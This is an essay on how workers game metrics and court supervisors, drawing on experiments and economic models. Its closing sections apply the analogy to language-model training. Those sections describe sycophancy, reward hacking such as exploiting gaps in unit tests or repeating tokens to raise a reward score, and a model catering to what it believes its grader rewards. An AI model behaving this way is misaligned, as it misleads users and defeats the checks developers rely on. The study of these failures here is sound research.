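In one version of the game, workers learned the manager's opinion on one of the topics and could secretly change their own before she saw it. When a worker's opinion differed from the manager's, he moved closer to hers 57% of the time and matched it exactly 11% of the time. Some people may simply like to agree, so the researchers also ran a version in which a random draw decided who got the 10 points and workers had nothing to gain by agreeing. Workers still moved closer 32% of the time.

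The prize explains the difference of 25 percentage points. By this count, more than half of the conformity would probably have happened without it. The prize explains a slightly larger share if conformity is measured by how far workers moved. On average, they closed 42% of the distance when the manager chose the winner, and 19% when the winner was chosen by a draw.

Workers were right to expect that agreeing with the manager would help them. *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, reports that when workers could not change their opinions, holding the opinion closest to the manager's raised a worker's chance of winning by 22 percentage points, while having the best quiz score raised it by 32 points. When managers knew that workers could change their opinions, the advantage of agreement fell to 10 points. Managers evidently gave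 less weight to agreement that might be insincere, but still gave it some.

Managers also differed widely in what they rewarded. Of the 71 whose choices the researchers could classify, 20 rewarded only quiz scores, 10 only agreement, 22 both, and 15 neither. The other four penalised good scores or agreement. A worker who did not know which kind of manager he had risked little by agreeing.

The researchers then tried to discourage this behaviour. Taking one point from workers who changed their opinion raised the share who kept it from 37% to 64%. Paying managers according to the workers' scores led them to reward ability more. When one worker had clearly done best, that worker won 84% of the time, up from 68%. But managers still rewarded agreement, and workers changed their opinions about as often as before. Using a longer quiz, which measured ability better, had little effect.

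The stakes were tiny. Winning was worth about 28 euro cents more than losing, and a student loses nothing by pretending to like a painting. People might be less willing to misstate their views to a boss they see every day, or more willing because their career depends on her. The experiment shows that evaluators reward irrelevant agreement even when they gain nothing from it, but not how often this happens at work.

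### Ingratiation and careers

Psychologists have studied ingratiation for longer than economists have. In *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon combined the results of earlier research and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly larger one on how much people liked the ingratiator. The effects varied with the tactic and how transparent it seemed.

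Robin and colleagues also cite a 2003 meta-analysis of influence tactics by Higgins, Judge and Ferris as evidence that ingratiation helps people's careers. In a 2006 survey, Westphal and Stern found that managers at large American companies used personal influence in place of elite credentials to get board seats. Survey evidence is harder to interpret than experimental evidence because people who are good at courting superiors may also have social skills that make them better at the job.

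### Can good relations be productive?

A worker who gets on with his supervisor may find out sooner what needs doing and get more useful advice from her. Working hard on what she cares about is also a large part of most jobs. Robin and colleagues acknowledge that shared opinions may make communication easier, but doubt this holds when the opinions are insincere.

The Chinese experiment only partly answers this objection. If paying close attention to the evaluator had been the most productive way to work, hiding his identity should have reduced performance, but performance improved. However, each graduate was supposed to serve two supervisors, so favouring one meant neglecting the other, whereas most employees have only one immediate boss. Courting that boss does harm when her wishes differ from the firm's, as with the store manager who prized service, or when employees spend time on favours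 and flattery instead of work. The experiment also lasted less than a year, which may be too short for the benefits of a good working relationship to show.

The Chinese results support the claim that telling workers exactly whom to please can divert them from work that other people value. They don't show that subjective evaluation is worse than none, because every graduate in the experiment faced a subjective evaluation, and in the Pakistani trial a manager's evaluation motivated teachers about as well as test scores did.

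### Why ratings are generous and bunched together

Most subjective ratings are good, another well-known problem that courting might seem to explain. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, cite research in which 60 to 70% of employees received one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. This upward bias, called leniency, tends to be stronger when ratings affect pay, when the manager knows little about the employee's real ability, and when the two are close.

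Ratings also differ too little from one another, which researchers call compression or centrality bias. At the drug company Merck in the 1980s, managers put more than 70% of employees in just three of thirteen rating categories. Kamphorst and Swank (2012), in *The Role of Performance Appraisals in Motivating Employees*, cite a study of 7,000 ratings in which 95% were either "Good" or "Outstanding", and another that found ratings on subjective measures were closer to the median than ratings on objective ones.

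Both biases can arise without flattery. In Golman and Bhatia's model, the manager wants to be accurate but feels worse about rating someone too low than too high. Suppose employees' ability averages 50 with a standard deviation of 8, and her impression of each employee has an error with a standard deviation of 6. Like the supervisor in Prendergast and Topel's model, she allows for her own error, which compresses her best estimates toward the average, to 56.4 for an employee who seems to be a 60 and 43.6 for one who seems to be a 40.

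Now suppose she considers each point of underrating six times as bad as a point of overrating. She raises the rating until the chance $p$ that it is too high is six times the chance that it is too low:

$$p = 6(1-p), \qquad p = \tfrac67.$$

In this example, that adds 5.1 points to every rating, so the two employees get 61.5 and 48.7, and the weaker one now looks almost average. If the rater could observe ability perfectly, she would rate accurately despite her fear of being unfair, because she would not risk underrating anyone.

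Kamphorst and Swank give a different explanation, which reverses the yes-men model by having the supervisor adapt her opinion to the subordinate's. A supervisor who has not seen how well an employee performed still has to tell him something. If she gets it wrong, he will conclude that she cannot judge his work and make less effort because he doubts that she will notice it. So she tries to guess what he thinks of himself. She also leans toward praise, partly because an able employee's effort is worth more and partly because confidence makes people work harder.

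In the Chinese experiment, colleagues rated graduates leniently even though graduates had little reason to court them. On average, 71% of a graduate's colleagues said she was among the top 10% of performers in the organisation. The programme was selective, but probably not selective enough to justify such ratings. High ratings are therefore poor evidence of courting. The experiment avoided this problem by comparing two supervisors' ratings of the same person, which cancelled out any generosity they shared.

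### Harder to catch than a false number

When Chicago's school system suspected that teachers had changed pupils' answers, it could test the pupils again. A supervisor's rating can't be checked this way, because there is no record of what she would have thought if nobody had courted her. A second supervisor's opinion helps, but two supervisors may disagree even when nobody has courted either of them. And if nearly everybody is rated "Good" or "Outstanding", an undeserved "Outstanding" will not attract attention.

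Colleagues are not much better placed to detect courting. VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), a summary by the researchers who ran the Chinese experiment, reports that colleagues had to guess which of two supervisors would be more positive about a graduate. When the graduate knew which supervisor would evaluate her, colleagues picked that supervisor 57% of the time. This is better than the 50% expected by chance, so some of the courting must have been visible, but such guesses would be a poor basis for accusing anyone.

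An evaluator may be the last to notice that she is being courted, since courting is likely to work less well when she sees through it, as happened with the managers in Lyon. Even the Chinese experiment detected courting only as an average across many graduates and could not identify which of them had done it, whereas the method used in Chicago could identify particular classrooms.

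## Are these two kinds of gaming or one?

A salesman who flatters his supervisor and one who brings forward next quarter's orders both put effort into something that raises their pay without making their work more valuable. If nothing else about the two cases matters, economists do not need separate theories for distorted metrics and courted supervisors.

### A supervisor's rating as one more metric

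Baker's model of distortion needs only a list of actions, what each is worth to the principal, and what each adds to the score. It makes no difference to the arithmetic whether a rule or a person produces the score. Suppose a supervisor's rating of a salesman rises by one point for each unit of selling and by $c$ points for each unit of flattery, which is worthless to the firm. Then $f=(1,0)$ and $g=(1,c)$, and the rating can deliver this share of the possible surplus:

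$$\frac{(f\cdot g)^2}{|f|^2|g|^2} = \frac{1}{1+c^2}.$$

If flattery has no effect on her, $c$ is zero and the firm gets the most it could. If flattery counts half as much as selling, the firm gets 80% of that. If it counts equally, the firm gets half, as it did with the sales metric that counted early orders. The same formula covers the store manager who cared too much about service, since her rating gives service more weight than the chain would.

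Baker and colleagues also model a supervisor's rating as having the same kind of flaw as a metric. The only qualitative difference is that no court can enforce a bonus based on the rating. A worker who suspects that his supervisor overrates certain things can concentrate on those, whether or not they help the firm. Courting an evaluator also fits the categories of neglect, padding and falsification. The Chinese graduates who favoured their evaluator's tasks may have neglected common work, flattery is padding, and a worker who lies to his supervisor about his work is falsifying the evidence she relies on.

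The trial in Pakistani private schools provides some evidence for this view. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, apply Baker's model both to pay based on test scores and to pay based on managers' ratings. Managers set goals for each teacher before anyone knew which pay scheme the school would get. Where ratings determined raises, goals that put more emphasis on test scores led to higher test scores but worse results on a survey of pupils' attitudes. The effect on attitudes is only marginally significant, but a single theory would predict it, because a manager who cares mainly about test scores should distort teaching in much the same way as a formula based on them.

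### Evaluators who learn to discount

One objection is that a metric counts early orders at full value until somebody rewrites it, whereas a supervisor may notice that she is hearing a lot of praise and adjust for it. How much this helps depends on how she adjusts.

If she subtracts the amount of flattery she expects from everyone, all ratings fall but $g$ stays the same. Each worker still gains $c$ points per unit of flattery, so he keeps flattering her, just as the managers in Holmstrom's model keep trying to impress employers who fully expect it. If she instead becomes sceptical of everything she sees, both numbers in $g$ shrink by the same proportion. This weakens the incentive but leaves the angle between $f$ and $g$ unchanged, and the firm could restore the old incentive by raising the bonus. She improves the rating only if she can tell flattery from work and reward it less. The managers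 in the Lyon experiment did this to some extent when they gave less weight to agreement that might be insincere. In the example, cutting $c$ from 1 to a half raises the firm's share from 50% to 80%.

Metrics are also revised in response to gaming, though more slowly than evaluators learn, so the difference is one of degree. The US Department of Labor, for example, kept rewriting its measures as job-training centres learned to game them. A worker paid on a metric usually knows what counts before he starts, while a worker facing a supervisor has to find out. But some metrics also leave people guessing, as when a student prepares for an unseen exam.

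### Changing the work or changing a mind

Anyone who read Heinz's accounts would have seen steady growth, but the engineer who shifted his estimate toward nine months gained only because his manager expected nine. One way to separate the two kinds of gaming is to imagine that, after a worker has finished, the firm replaces his evaluator with an equally competent stranger who sees the same work and records. Whatever the worker loses by the switch is what he had gained by tailoring his behaviour to the first evaluator. The salesman who brought orders forward would keep all his gains, but the flatterer would lose everything he had earned by flattery.

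De Janvry and colleagues came close to running this test. They compared each evaluator's rating with a second supervisor's, so the gap is an estimate of how much tailoring raised the evaluator's rating.

In *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, Gibbons and Kaplan describe distorted metrics with $f$ and $g$ but put influence in a separate framework that has no pay formula. In that framework, one person privately learns something about the state of the world and then takes an action that can affect what a second person observes. The second person makes a decision that affects them both, and influence matters because it can change that decision.

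Moving orders around wastes a salesman's effort, but a yes-man can also cause his manager to make a bad decision, and Baker's formula doesn't account for that harm. Candour can't be added to the single theory as one more valuable action that the score leaves out, like service, because the entries in $f$ are fixed numbers and the value of candour depends on what the manager already believes. An honest estimate of six months is worth a great deal to a manager who expects nine and very little to one who expects six.

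Falsified metrics can also mislead decision-makers. The Chicago teachers who changed answer sheets deceived the officials who decided which schools to put on probation. But the altered sheets would have fooled any official, so the teachers didn't need to learn what a particular one thought. Of the four proposed differences, this need to learn what a particular evaluator thinks best supports treating the two as separate kinds of gaming, but it distinguishes ways of raising a score rather than kinds of score.

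### Detection and broken promises

Outsiders have difficulty detecting both courting and neglect of work that a metric leaves out. Ease of detection mostly distinguishes falsification from other forms of gaming.

Baker and colleagues distinguish incentives by whether the employer can go back on its promise. This matters a great deal to the worker, but does not determine how he games his evaluation. Even if a court could enforce a bonus tied to his supervisor's written rating, he would still have a reason to flatter her.

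An employer can also keep discretion over how much a metric counts. Baker and colleagues describe a composite law firm from a business school case, whose pay committee collected figures on each partner's billable hours, fees and clients. The committee did not disclose how it weighted these figures because it feared that partners would focus on the formula instead of the firm's profits. A partner could benefit both from billing more hours and from convincing the committee that hours mattered most.

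### Scores that depend on both

Many common ways of judging work combine a rule with somebody's opinion, and the four proposed differences do not classify them consistently.

| How the work is judged | Is the rule fixed in advance? | Whose opinion can the worker sway? | What can an outsider check? | Can the employer withhold the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer satisfaction score | The formula is, but the opinions are not | The customers' | The average, but not the reasons for it | Not if the contract names the score |
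| Teaching evaluations | The formula is, but the opinions are not | The students' | The average, but not the reasons for it | Yes, if a committee decides on promotion |
| Rating against a rubric | The criteria are, but not how the rater applies them | The rater's, where the criteria leave room | A second rater can score the same work | It depends on the contract |
| Target negotiated with a boss | Only after they agree on it | The boss's, mostly before the work starts | The result, but not whether the target was too easy | Not if the contract names a recorded figure |
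| Accounts approved by an auditor | The accounting rules are, but many estimates are not | The auditor's | Another auditor can repeat much of the work | Not if the contract names the figure |

A car salesman can earn a high satisfaction score by serving customers well, giving them discounts at the dealer's expense, or telling them that his bonus depends on a perfect score. The discount would please almost any customer, but the plea works only on those who feel sorry for him. Learned reward models, which AI developers train on people's preferences, similarly combine a metric with an evaluator's judgment because they are fixed formulas built from opinions.

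Baker and colleagues count a professor's teaching-evaluation ratings and number of publications as objective measures. The ratings fit their definition because anyone can compute the average. But a lecturer might also raise that average by grading generously, and the tenure committee adds its own opinion of the candidate.

Rubrics should make ratings more accurate. Golman and Bhatia conclude from their model that well-defined criteria reduce the manager's uncertainty and so make ratings less inflated. But workers can also see from a rubric what will not count. As the rubric becomes more detailed, they gain less from courting the rater and more from neglecting whatever it omits.

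At O.M. Scott, a company that investors bought from the conglomerate ITT, half of a top manager's bonus depended on company-wide financial goals. The other half depended on personal goals that he negotiated each year with his superior, who also judged whether he had met them. He had reason to court her both when they set the goals and when she assessed the results. If a goal is a number, a manager only has to convince his superior beforehand that an easy target is hard, and he can then report the result honestly.

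Auditors check a company's accounts against published rules, but the rules leave room for estimates, such as how many customers will never pay their bills. A manager whose bonus depends on earnings can try to persuade the auditor to accept an optimistic estimate. If he succeeds, he has done both kinds of gaming at once, because he distorted the metric by courting the evaluator.

Some employers combine metrics with supervisors' judgment in the pay plan. In *Subjective Adjustments to Objective Performance Measures*, Woods (2008) studied a large internal audit organisation that let supervisors adjust its managers' metrics up or down. Data on 434 measures for 111 managers showed that this discretion had both benefits and drawbacks.

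### Using a rating to correct a metric

Suppose a salesman can put effort into selling, service and flattery, and the firm values the first two equally and flattery not at all, so $f=(1,1,0)$. Sales figures measure only selling, so a bonus on sales alone can achieve at most half of the possible surplus. His supervisor's rating reflects service and flattery equally, so a bonus on the rating alone can achieve at most a quarter. If the firm uses both, the best plan pays a bonus of 1 on sales and 0.5 on the rating. He then does one unit of selling and half a unit each of service and flattery, and the firm gets three quarters of the possible surplus, so it does better by accepting some flattery in order to get some service.

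This assumes that the worker trusts the firm to pay the bonus. Baker and colleagues (1994) model what happens when he may not. The worker chooses his effort $a$, which is also the probability that he makes a contribution worth 1 to the firm. This effort costs him $\gamma a^2$. The metric records a success with probability $\mu a$, where $\mu$ averages 1 but varies from day to day, and the worker knows its value before he starts. A little work produces a good figure when $\mu$ is high, but even excellent work rarely registers as a success when $\mu$ is near zero.

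The firm pays $\beta$ for a success on the metric and $b$ when the supervisor judges that he has contributed. He responds by choosing

$$a = \frac{b+\mu\beta}{2\gamma}.$$

The firm would like the same effort, $1/2\gamma$, every day. If the supervisor judges perfectly, a bonus of $b=1$ achieves this on its own. A bonus on the metric makes his effort rise and fall with $\mu$, so he works too hard on some days and too little on others. If $v$ is the variance of $\mu$, the best bonus on the metric is $(1-b)/(1+v)$, and the firm gets this share of the possible surplus:

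$$1-(1-b)^2\,\frac{v}{1+v}.$$

With $v=2$ and no subjective bonus, the firm gets a third. It would like to promise $b=1$, but the worker knows that it could keep the money and go back to paying on the metric alone. If the metric is good enough to be profitable by itself, and $r$ is the firm's discount rate, the largest promise he can believe is

$$b = 2-4\gamma r\,\frac{1+v}{v},$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Baker and colleagues use $\gamma=3$ in their illustrations. At a discount rate of 8%, the firm can then promise a bonus of 0.56 and gets 87% of the possible surplus. At 10%, it can promise only 0.2 and gets 57%. At 12%, he will not believe any promise, and the firm is back to a third. The supervisor's judgement is equally good in all three cases, so the firm's losses come entirely from lack of trust.

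If the supervisor's judgement is distorted, the firm should rely less on it and more on the metric. Baker and colleagues assume that her errors are unrelated to the metric's, but if she bases her opinion on the sales figures, her rating will do little to correct them.

She can also decide afterward how much a result on the metric is worth, and pay less for a good result that came easily. Lincoln Electric may have done something like this, since its supervisors' ratings also considered output, so the company could allow for the conditions each worker had faced.

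Baker and colleagues think the model also explains events at IBM around 1990. As the company's prospects worsened, it pressed staff to take "voluntary" early retirement, and employees doubted it would honour its tradition of lifetime employment. IBM then reorganised into more independent units and judged them on revenue, profit and cash. This fits the prediction that a firm with less to lose will rely more on metrics, though a company in trouble has other reasons to watch its figures closely.

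### Paying teachers by test scores or by ratings

Andrabi and Brown's trial is a rare direct comparison of the two kinds of incentive. Over one calendar year, teachers in the control schools got a raise of 5%. In the other schools, teachers competed with their colleagues for raises of 0 to 10%. Some of these schools ranked teachers by how much their pupils' test scores improved compared with pupils who started at the same level. In the rest, a manager ranked teachers on four to ten criteria she chose, such as improving pupils' spoken English or helping with an after-school event.

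Basing teachers' pay on test scores raised those scores by 0.092 standard deviations, and basing it on managers' ratings raised test scores by 0.086. Both schemes also raised scores on questions taken from outside tests, which teachers could not easily have drilled.

The evidence of harm to other outcomes is weaker. On an index of attitudes such as love of learning, ethics and curiosity, pupils did 0.05 standard deviations worse when their teachers' pay depended on test scores than when it depended on ratings. This difference is significant only at the 10% level, and neither group differed significantly from the control schools. The clearest result was that pupils of teachers paid on test scores were more likely to want to change schools than those of teachers paid on ratings.

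Classroom videos support this. Teachers paid on test scores spent about five times as long on test preparation as teachers in the control schools, but still less than a minute of a 20-minute observation. Their classrooms were also somewhat more negative, with more yelling and harsher discipline. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of Performance Pay among Private School Teachers in Pakistan*, the changes in teaching occurred mainly among teachers who had not chosen performance pay when the researchers offered it earlier.

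The trial does not show that teachers refrained from courting their managers. In a survey, teachers whose raises depended on ratings were no more likely to report that colleagues did favours for managers, negotiated with them or bribed them. But only 124 teachers paid on test scores answered these questions, and they reported favours about as often, even though a favour to a manager could not have changed a pupil's score. Some questions concerned other schools or the whole school system, so the answers may be weak evidence about a teacher's own pay scheme.

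Ratings had other problems. Andrabi and Brown report that, in a companion study, male teachers got ratings 10% higher than comparable female teachers, but only when the ratings affected raises. In the 20% of schools where teachers considered their manager's ratings least accurate, rating-based pay had no detectable effect on test scores.

Conditions in the trial also favoured ratings. Managers observed each teacher's lessons nearly five times a year, about twice as often as in American schools. Because a teacher's raise depended on rank within the school, a manager could not give everyone a large raise, and the school could not save money by rating everyone badly. This rule largely removed the employer's temptation to underrate workers, which is central to Baker and colleagues' model.

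### When supervisors have too much freedom

Supervisors do not always use their discretion to correct a metric. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) studied a retail bank that based bonuses on a balanced scorecard, a set of financial and non-financial measures, and let supervisors decide how much each measure counted. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, supervisors ignored some measures, added factors that were not on the scorecard, and changed their criteria between periods. They weighted financial measures more heavily than non-financial ones, and did not favour the non-financial measures that best predicted financial results. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually dropped the scorecard.

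Those complaints show how discretion can destroy the trust that subjective bonuses depend on, even when the firm pays every bonus it promised. They do not prove that supervisors had favourites or that anyone had courted them. Gibbons and Kaplan suggest that managers who develop a scorecard together also come to agree on how to use it, which might have prevented some of the trouble.

Supervising the supervisors can also help. Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri (2026), in *Hierarchy and Performance Pay*, randomly assigned 131 subdistricts of Punjab's agricultural advice service to different bonus schemes. One based bonuses on digital records of staff activity, a second let supervisors divide the bonuses, and a third did the same but added light oversight of the supervisors. All three increased contact with farmers. Paying for recorded activity mainly produced repeat visits to the same farmers, whereas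 discretion with oversight led supervisors to schedule more training sessions and cover a wider area. Oversight also reduced favouritism in the bonuses. However, meetings with farmers got longer under all three schemes, even though the multitask model suggests that staff paid for activity would cut them short.

### Remedies that work against each other

Weaker incentives reduce both the gaming of metrics and the courting of supervisors, and a second measure with different flaws can help with either. Other remedies help with one problem but worsen the other. Publishing exact criteria leaves less room for favouritism, but shows workers what they can safely neglect. Giving supervisors more discretion lets them reward what the metric omits, but also gives workers more reason to court them.

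Baker and colleagues suggest using several evaluators, as universities do when a committee decides on tenure. A candidate judged by one professor can cater to that professor's taste in research. If each member of a committee has different biases, no single bias is worth catering to. Keeping the members' names confidential makes catering harder still, as hiding the evaluator's identity did in the Chinese experiment. But adding members doesn't stop candidates from gaming a metric that all the members rely on.

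A large group of evaluators can create its own problems. *Power to the Personnel?* (Kala and McKelway, 2026) compares employee awards chosen by a manager with awards chosen by co-workers' votes. The manager's winners tended to have good attendance and high productivity. Winners of the vote also had good attendance, but they tended to be more sociable and more likely to share the reward with colleagues in exchange for votes. Letting the manager choose had a drawback too, because workers then talked to one another less about their work.

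The evidence does not support a sharp division between gaming metrics and courting supervisors, because most ways of judging work leave room for both. A worker can learn what raises a score and also what the person who gives it thinks and likes. Courting works better when the rules leave more to opinion and when the worker knows more about the person whose opinion counts. Jobs therefore fall on a scale between the two, and an employer can roughly estimate where a job falls by having someone the worker has never met rate the same work.

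## From workers to AI models: the argument for a matching division

The blog post *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* pairs each way of training a language model with a kind of failure. Training on human approval produces sycophancy. Training against an automatic checker produces a "literal genie", a model that satisfies the check by whatever means work. Training on another AI model's approval produces trickery where the judge is easy to fool, and training on human text produces human vices such as jealousy and spite. According to the post, these pairings are a rule of thumb, and the failures should mix when developers mix the methods.

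The pairings for human approval and automatic checkers are the ones that workplace economics would suggest. The argument has four premises:

1. Preference-based training resembles subjective evaluation, because the reward depends on what people think of an answer.
2. Verifiable-reward training resembles pay based on a metric, because a rule fixed in advance determines the reward.
3. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward most cheaply.
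4. The cheapest way to earn reward is to please people in preference-based training, and to exploit the check in verifiable-reward training.

If all four premises are true, sycophancy should come mainly from training on preferences, and reward hacking mainly from training against checkers. But each premise needs qualifying, and the qualifications change the prediction.

The comparison between AI systems and employees is older than today's chatbots. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) likened a developer writing a reward function to a firm writing a contract. Neither can foresee every situation or specify everything they care about. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such mistakes "routine, predictable,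 and largely unavoidable".

They also point out two differences between employees and AI systems. First, employees have interests of their own, so a firm has to pay them to put its interests first. An AI system gets its goal from the developer, and a conflict arises only because the reward differs from what the developer wants. Second, culture and law fill the gaps in human contracts. Both sides understand, for example, that a promise to deliver peas next Tuesday does not hold if a hurricane destroys the crop. Language models have since learned much about such norms from human text, but a checker that ignores the norms gives no reward for following them.

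### Raters with no promotions to offer

Milgrom's theory of influence activities assumes that a worker has a stake in his manager's decisions. A language model has no career and no personal tie to its raters. Most of the economic models can still apply, because they assume only that behaviour responds to rewards. But the difference rules out some results, such as Holmstrom's finding that people try hardest to impress an employer when they are new.

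A model also learns from the pooled judgements of many raters, with no information about who will rate a given answer. Its position resembles that of the Chinese graduates who did not know which supervisor would evaluate them. If raters are evenly split on a question, an answer that takes either side pleases half of them, so tailoring answers to raters' views gains nothing on average. The model can still learn to cater to tastes that most raters share.

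A user's stated opinion weakens this protection. A prompt such as "I think the answer is X" is a much clearer hint than the engineer in the yes-men example got from his manager. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with the prompt, the model can learn to agree with whatever the user has said. This requires no information about the rater, and the habit carries over to new users. In a workplace, the person whose views the worker matches usually also decides his reward, whereas in AI training the rater who supplies the reward may not be the user whose view the model matches.

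*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests that a rater might favour an answer that agrees with another person's false belief because the answer may seem more supportive or because the rater may share the belief. A rater who shares it is like the yes-man's manager, who judges work by comparing it with her own opinion. The paper conjectures that sycophancy will be worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. It also notes that the same bias can favour opposite claims in different prompts, so a developer cannot remove it by including both sides of every debate.

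Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) report in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that the strength of the bias depends on who rates and how. They found only a weak preference for agreement in three sets of human ratings. They also found that showing models a user's profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, which fits the idea that knowing the user's views makes them easier to match.

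In RLHF, training can exploit the reward model's mistakes as well as the raters'. Lambert gives the example of a model that repeats rare tokens because they happen to raise its score, though no human rater would like the result. AI judges can also exaggerate human tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they favoured sycophantic answers about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

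### Checkers with no opinion to match

A set of unit tests or an answer key is close to what economists call an objective metric. But unlike a salesman who has read his commission plan, an AI model usually has to learn by trial and error what is rewarded.

Training against a good checker should reduce sycophancy on the questions the checker covers. If a user suggests a wrong answer to a mathematics problem and the model agrees, its answer will not match the key and will receive no reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* argues that a checker that rewarded agreement with false claims would be a specification failure, since a correct one would distinguish true answers from false ones. A reward model that favours agreement, by contrast, may accurately reflect what raters prefer. There is no obvious reason, however, for training against a checker to reduce sycophancy on requests for personal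 advice, which no program can mark.

A model may still attend to its evaluator when that evaluator is not human. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that an OpenAI model increasingly followed what it believed its grader rewarded as it underwent reinforcement learning on capabilities, even where users or developers wanted something else. This resembles courting an evaluator more than optimising a fixed number.

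### What makes a behaviour cheap

In Baker's model, an action is cheap if it takes little effort. A language model does not get tired, so "cheap" has to mean something else. On the training objective described earlier, in which $\beta$ sets the penalty for straying from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best possible model gives each answer the probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

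where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer becomes common if it earns a high reward or if the starting model already gave it often. The penalty plays the part of the cost of effort, so a cheap behaviour is one that the starting model already shows fairly often.

Suppose the starting model solves a coding problem in 30% of its attempts, exploits a gap in the tests in 3%, and fails in 67%. Solutions and exploits both earn a reward of 1. With $\beta=0.5$, training raises solutions to 71% and exploits to 7%, and reduces failures to 22%. Both kinds of passing answer become more than twice as common, but there are still ten solutions for every exploit because the reward does not distinguish between them.

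This calculation treats every answer separately, whereas real training changes parameters that affect many answers at once. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when that tips the balance toward exploits. They assume that the checker stays fixed and passes every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let $q$ be the share of passing answers that are wrong. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which a change of parameters most increases the log-probability of correct answers, wrong answers that pass, and answers that fail. If training follows the reward smoothly, with no penalty, $q$ grows exactly when

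$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,|s_H-s_G|^2>0.$$

The first term is positive if the changes that make correct answers more likely than failures also make exploits more likely than correct answers. For example, a model that learns to pay attention to the listed test cases may get better both at solving the problem and at handling only those cases. The term can also be negative, which means that learning to solve problems properly displaces exploits. The second term is never negative and grows as exploits become more common, so exploitation can reinforce itself. When the shift toward exploits outweighs the gain from more answers passing, the reward rises while the number of correct answers falls.

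Because starting probabilities matter so much, habits from pretraining can determine which behaviors later rewards amplify. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that three open models were already sycophantic before any reward stage. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies of purely pretrained models disagreed. A firm that hires a flatterer has not taught him to flatter, even if its managers later reward him for it. The matching division therefore has to be a claim about what each kind of training adds, so finding sycophancy in a finished model does not by itself support it.

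### When preference training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an exact condition for when optimising a reward makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $A$ be 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. If training reaches the best model described above, the share of endorsing answers changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}.$$

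The covariance measures whether answers that endorse the user's view tend to earn higher rewards than the other answers the starting model might write. Training increases agreement if the covariance is positive and makes the model more willing to correct the user if it is negative. The change for a set of prompts is the average of the right-hand side over that set.

The formula can also be written in terms of the starting rate of agreement, $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among endorsing answers and $m_0$ the average among corrections. The change is then

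$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores every endorsing answer one point higher than every correction, which is the gap it would learn if raters chose the endorsing answer 73% of the time. With $\beta=1$, a model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time ends up agreeing 40% of the time. One that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7%, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model almost always corrects the user.

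A weak bias can have large effects if the penalty is light. If raters choose the endorsing answer only 55% of the time, the gap is about 0.2 points. With $\beta=1$, agreement rises from 20% to 23%, but with $\beta=0.1$ it rises to 65%. The small average preference that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured therefore isn't enough to predict how much sycophancy training on those ratings would produce.

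When training pressure is weak, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on which group of answers has the higher average reward. Under stronger pressure, a few exceptional answers can reverse the direction. Suppose corrections always score 1, while nine in ten endorsing answers score 0 and the rest score 4, so corrections average 1 and endorsing answers average 0.4. Under weak pressure ($\beta=10$), agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. Under stronger pressure ($\beta=1$), it rises to 37%, because training shifts the model toward the few endorsing answers that score 4. A developer who compares only average scores might miss this and expect the reward model to make the language model more honest.

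Counting how often raters prefer agreement can also mislead in the other direction. The reward gap depends on the average log-odds of their choices, so a few pairs in which raters overwhelmingly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer agreement. If raters choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the remaining pair, the average log-odds of choosing agreement are slightly negative. A reward model that fits these choices exactly then gives corrections the higher average score, even though raters choose agreement more often.

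The paper tested the theory on questions with an added wrong suggestion from the user or an added challenge to the model's first answer. For roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections. Generating several answers and picking the one with the highest score increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on questions where corrections scored higher. So training on preferences pushes toward sycophancy only where the reward favours agreement, which it did not on most of these questions.

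The paper also derives the smallest change to the reward that would stop agreement from rising, which is a penalty on answers that agree. In the example with a one-point gap, a one-point penalty would keep agreement at 20%. Applying the penalty requires a program that can recognise agreement, and a model trained against that program might learn to agree in ways the program misses, so the remedy for courting raters could create a check for the model to exploit.

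### Other ways to earn an easy reward

Preference rewards tend to favour long, confident answers as well as agreeable ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that because these features go together, correcting a reward's bias toward one can push the model toward another. Length and confidence do not depend on what the user believes, so a model that pads its answers to suit raters in general is doing something closer to inflating a metric than to matching one person's opinion. The same paper notes that answers also grow longer under rewards based on a list of criteria, so length is a poor indicator of which kind of reward a model was trained on.

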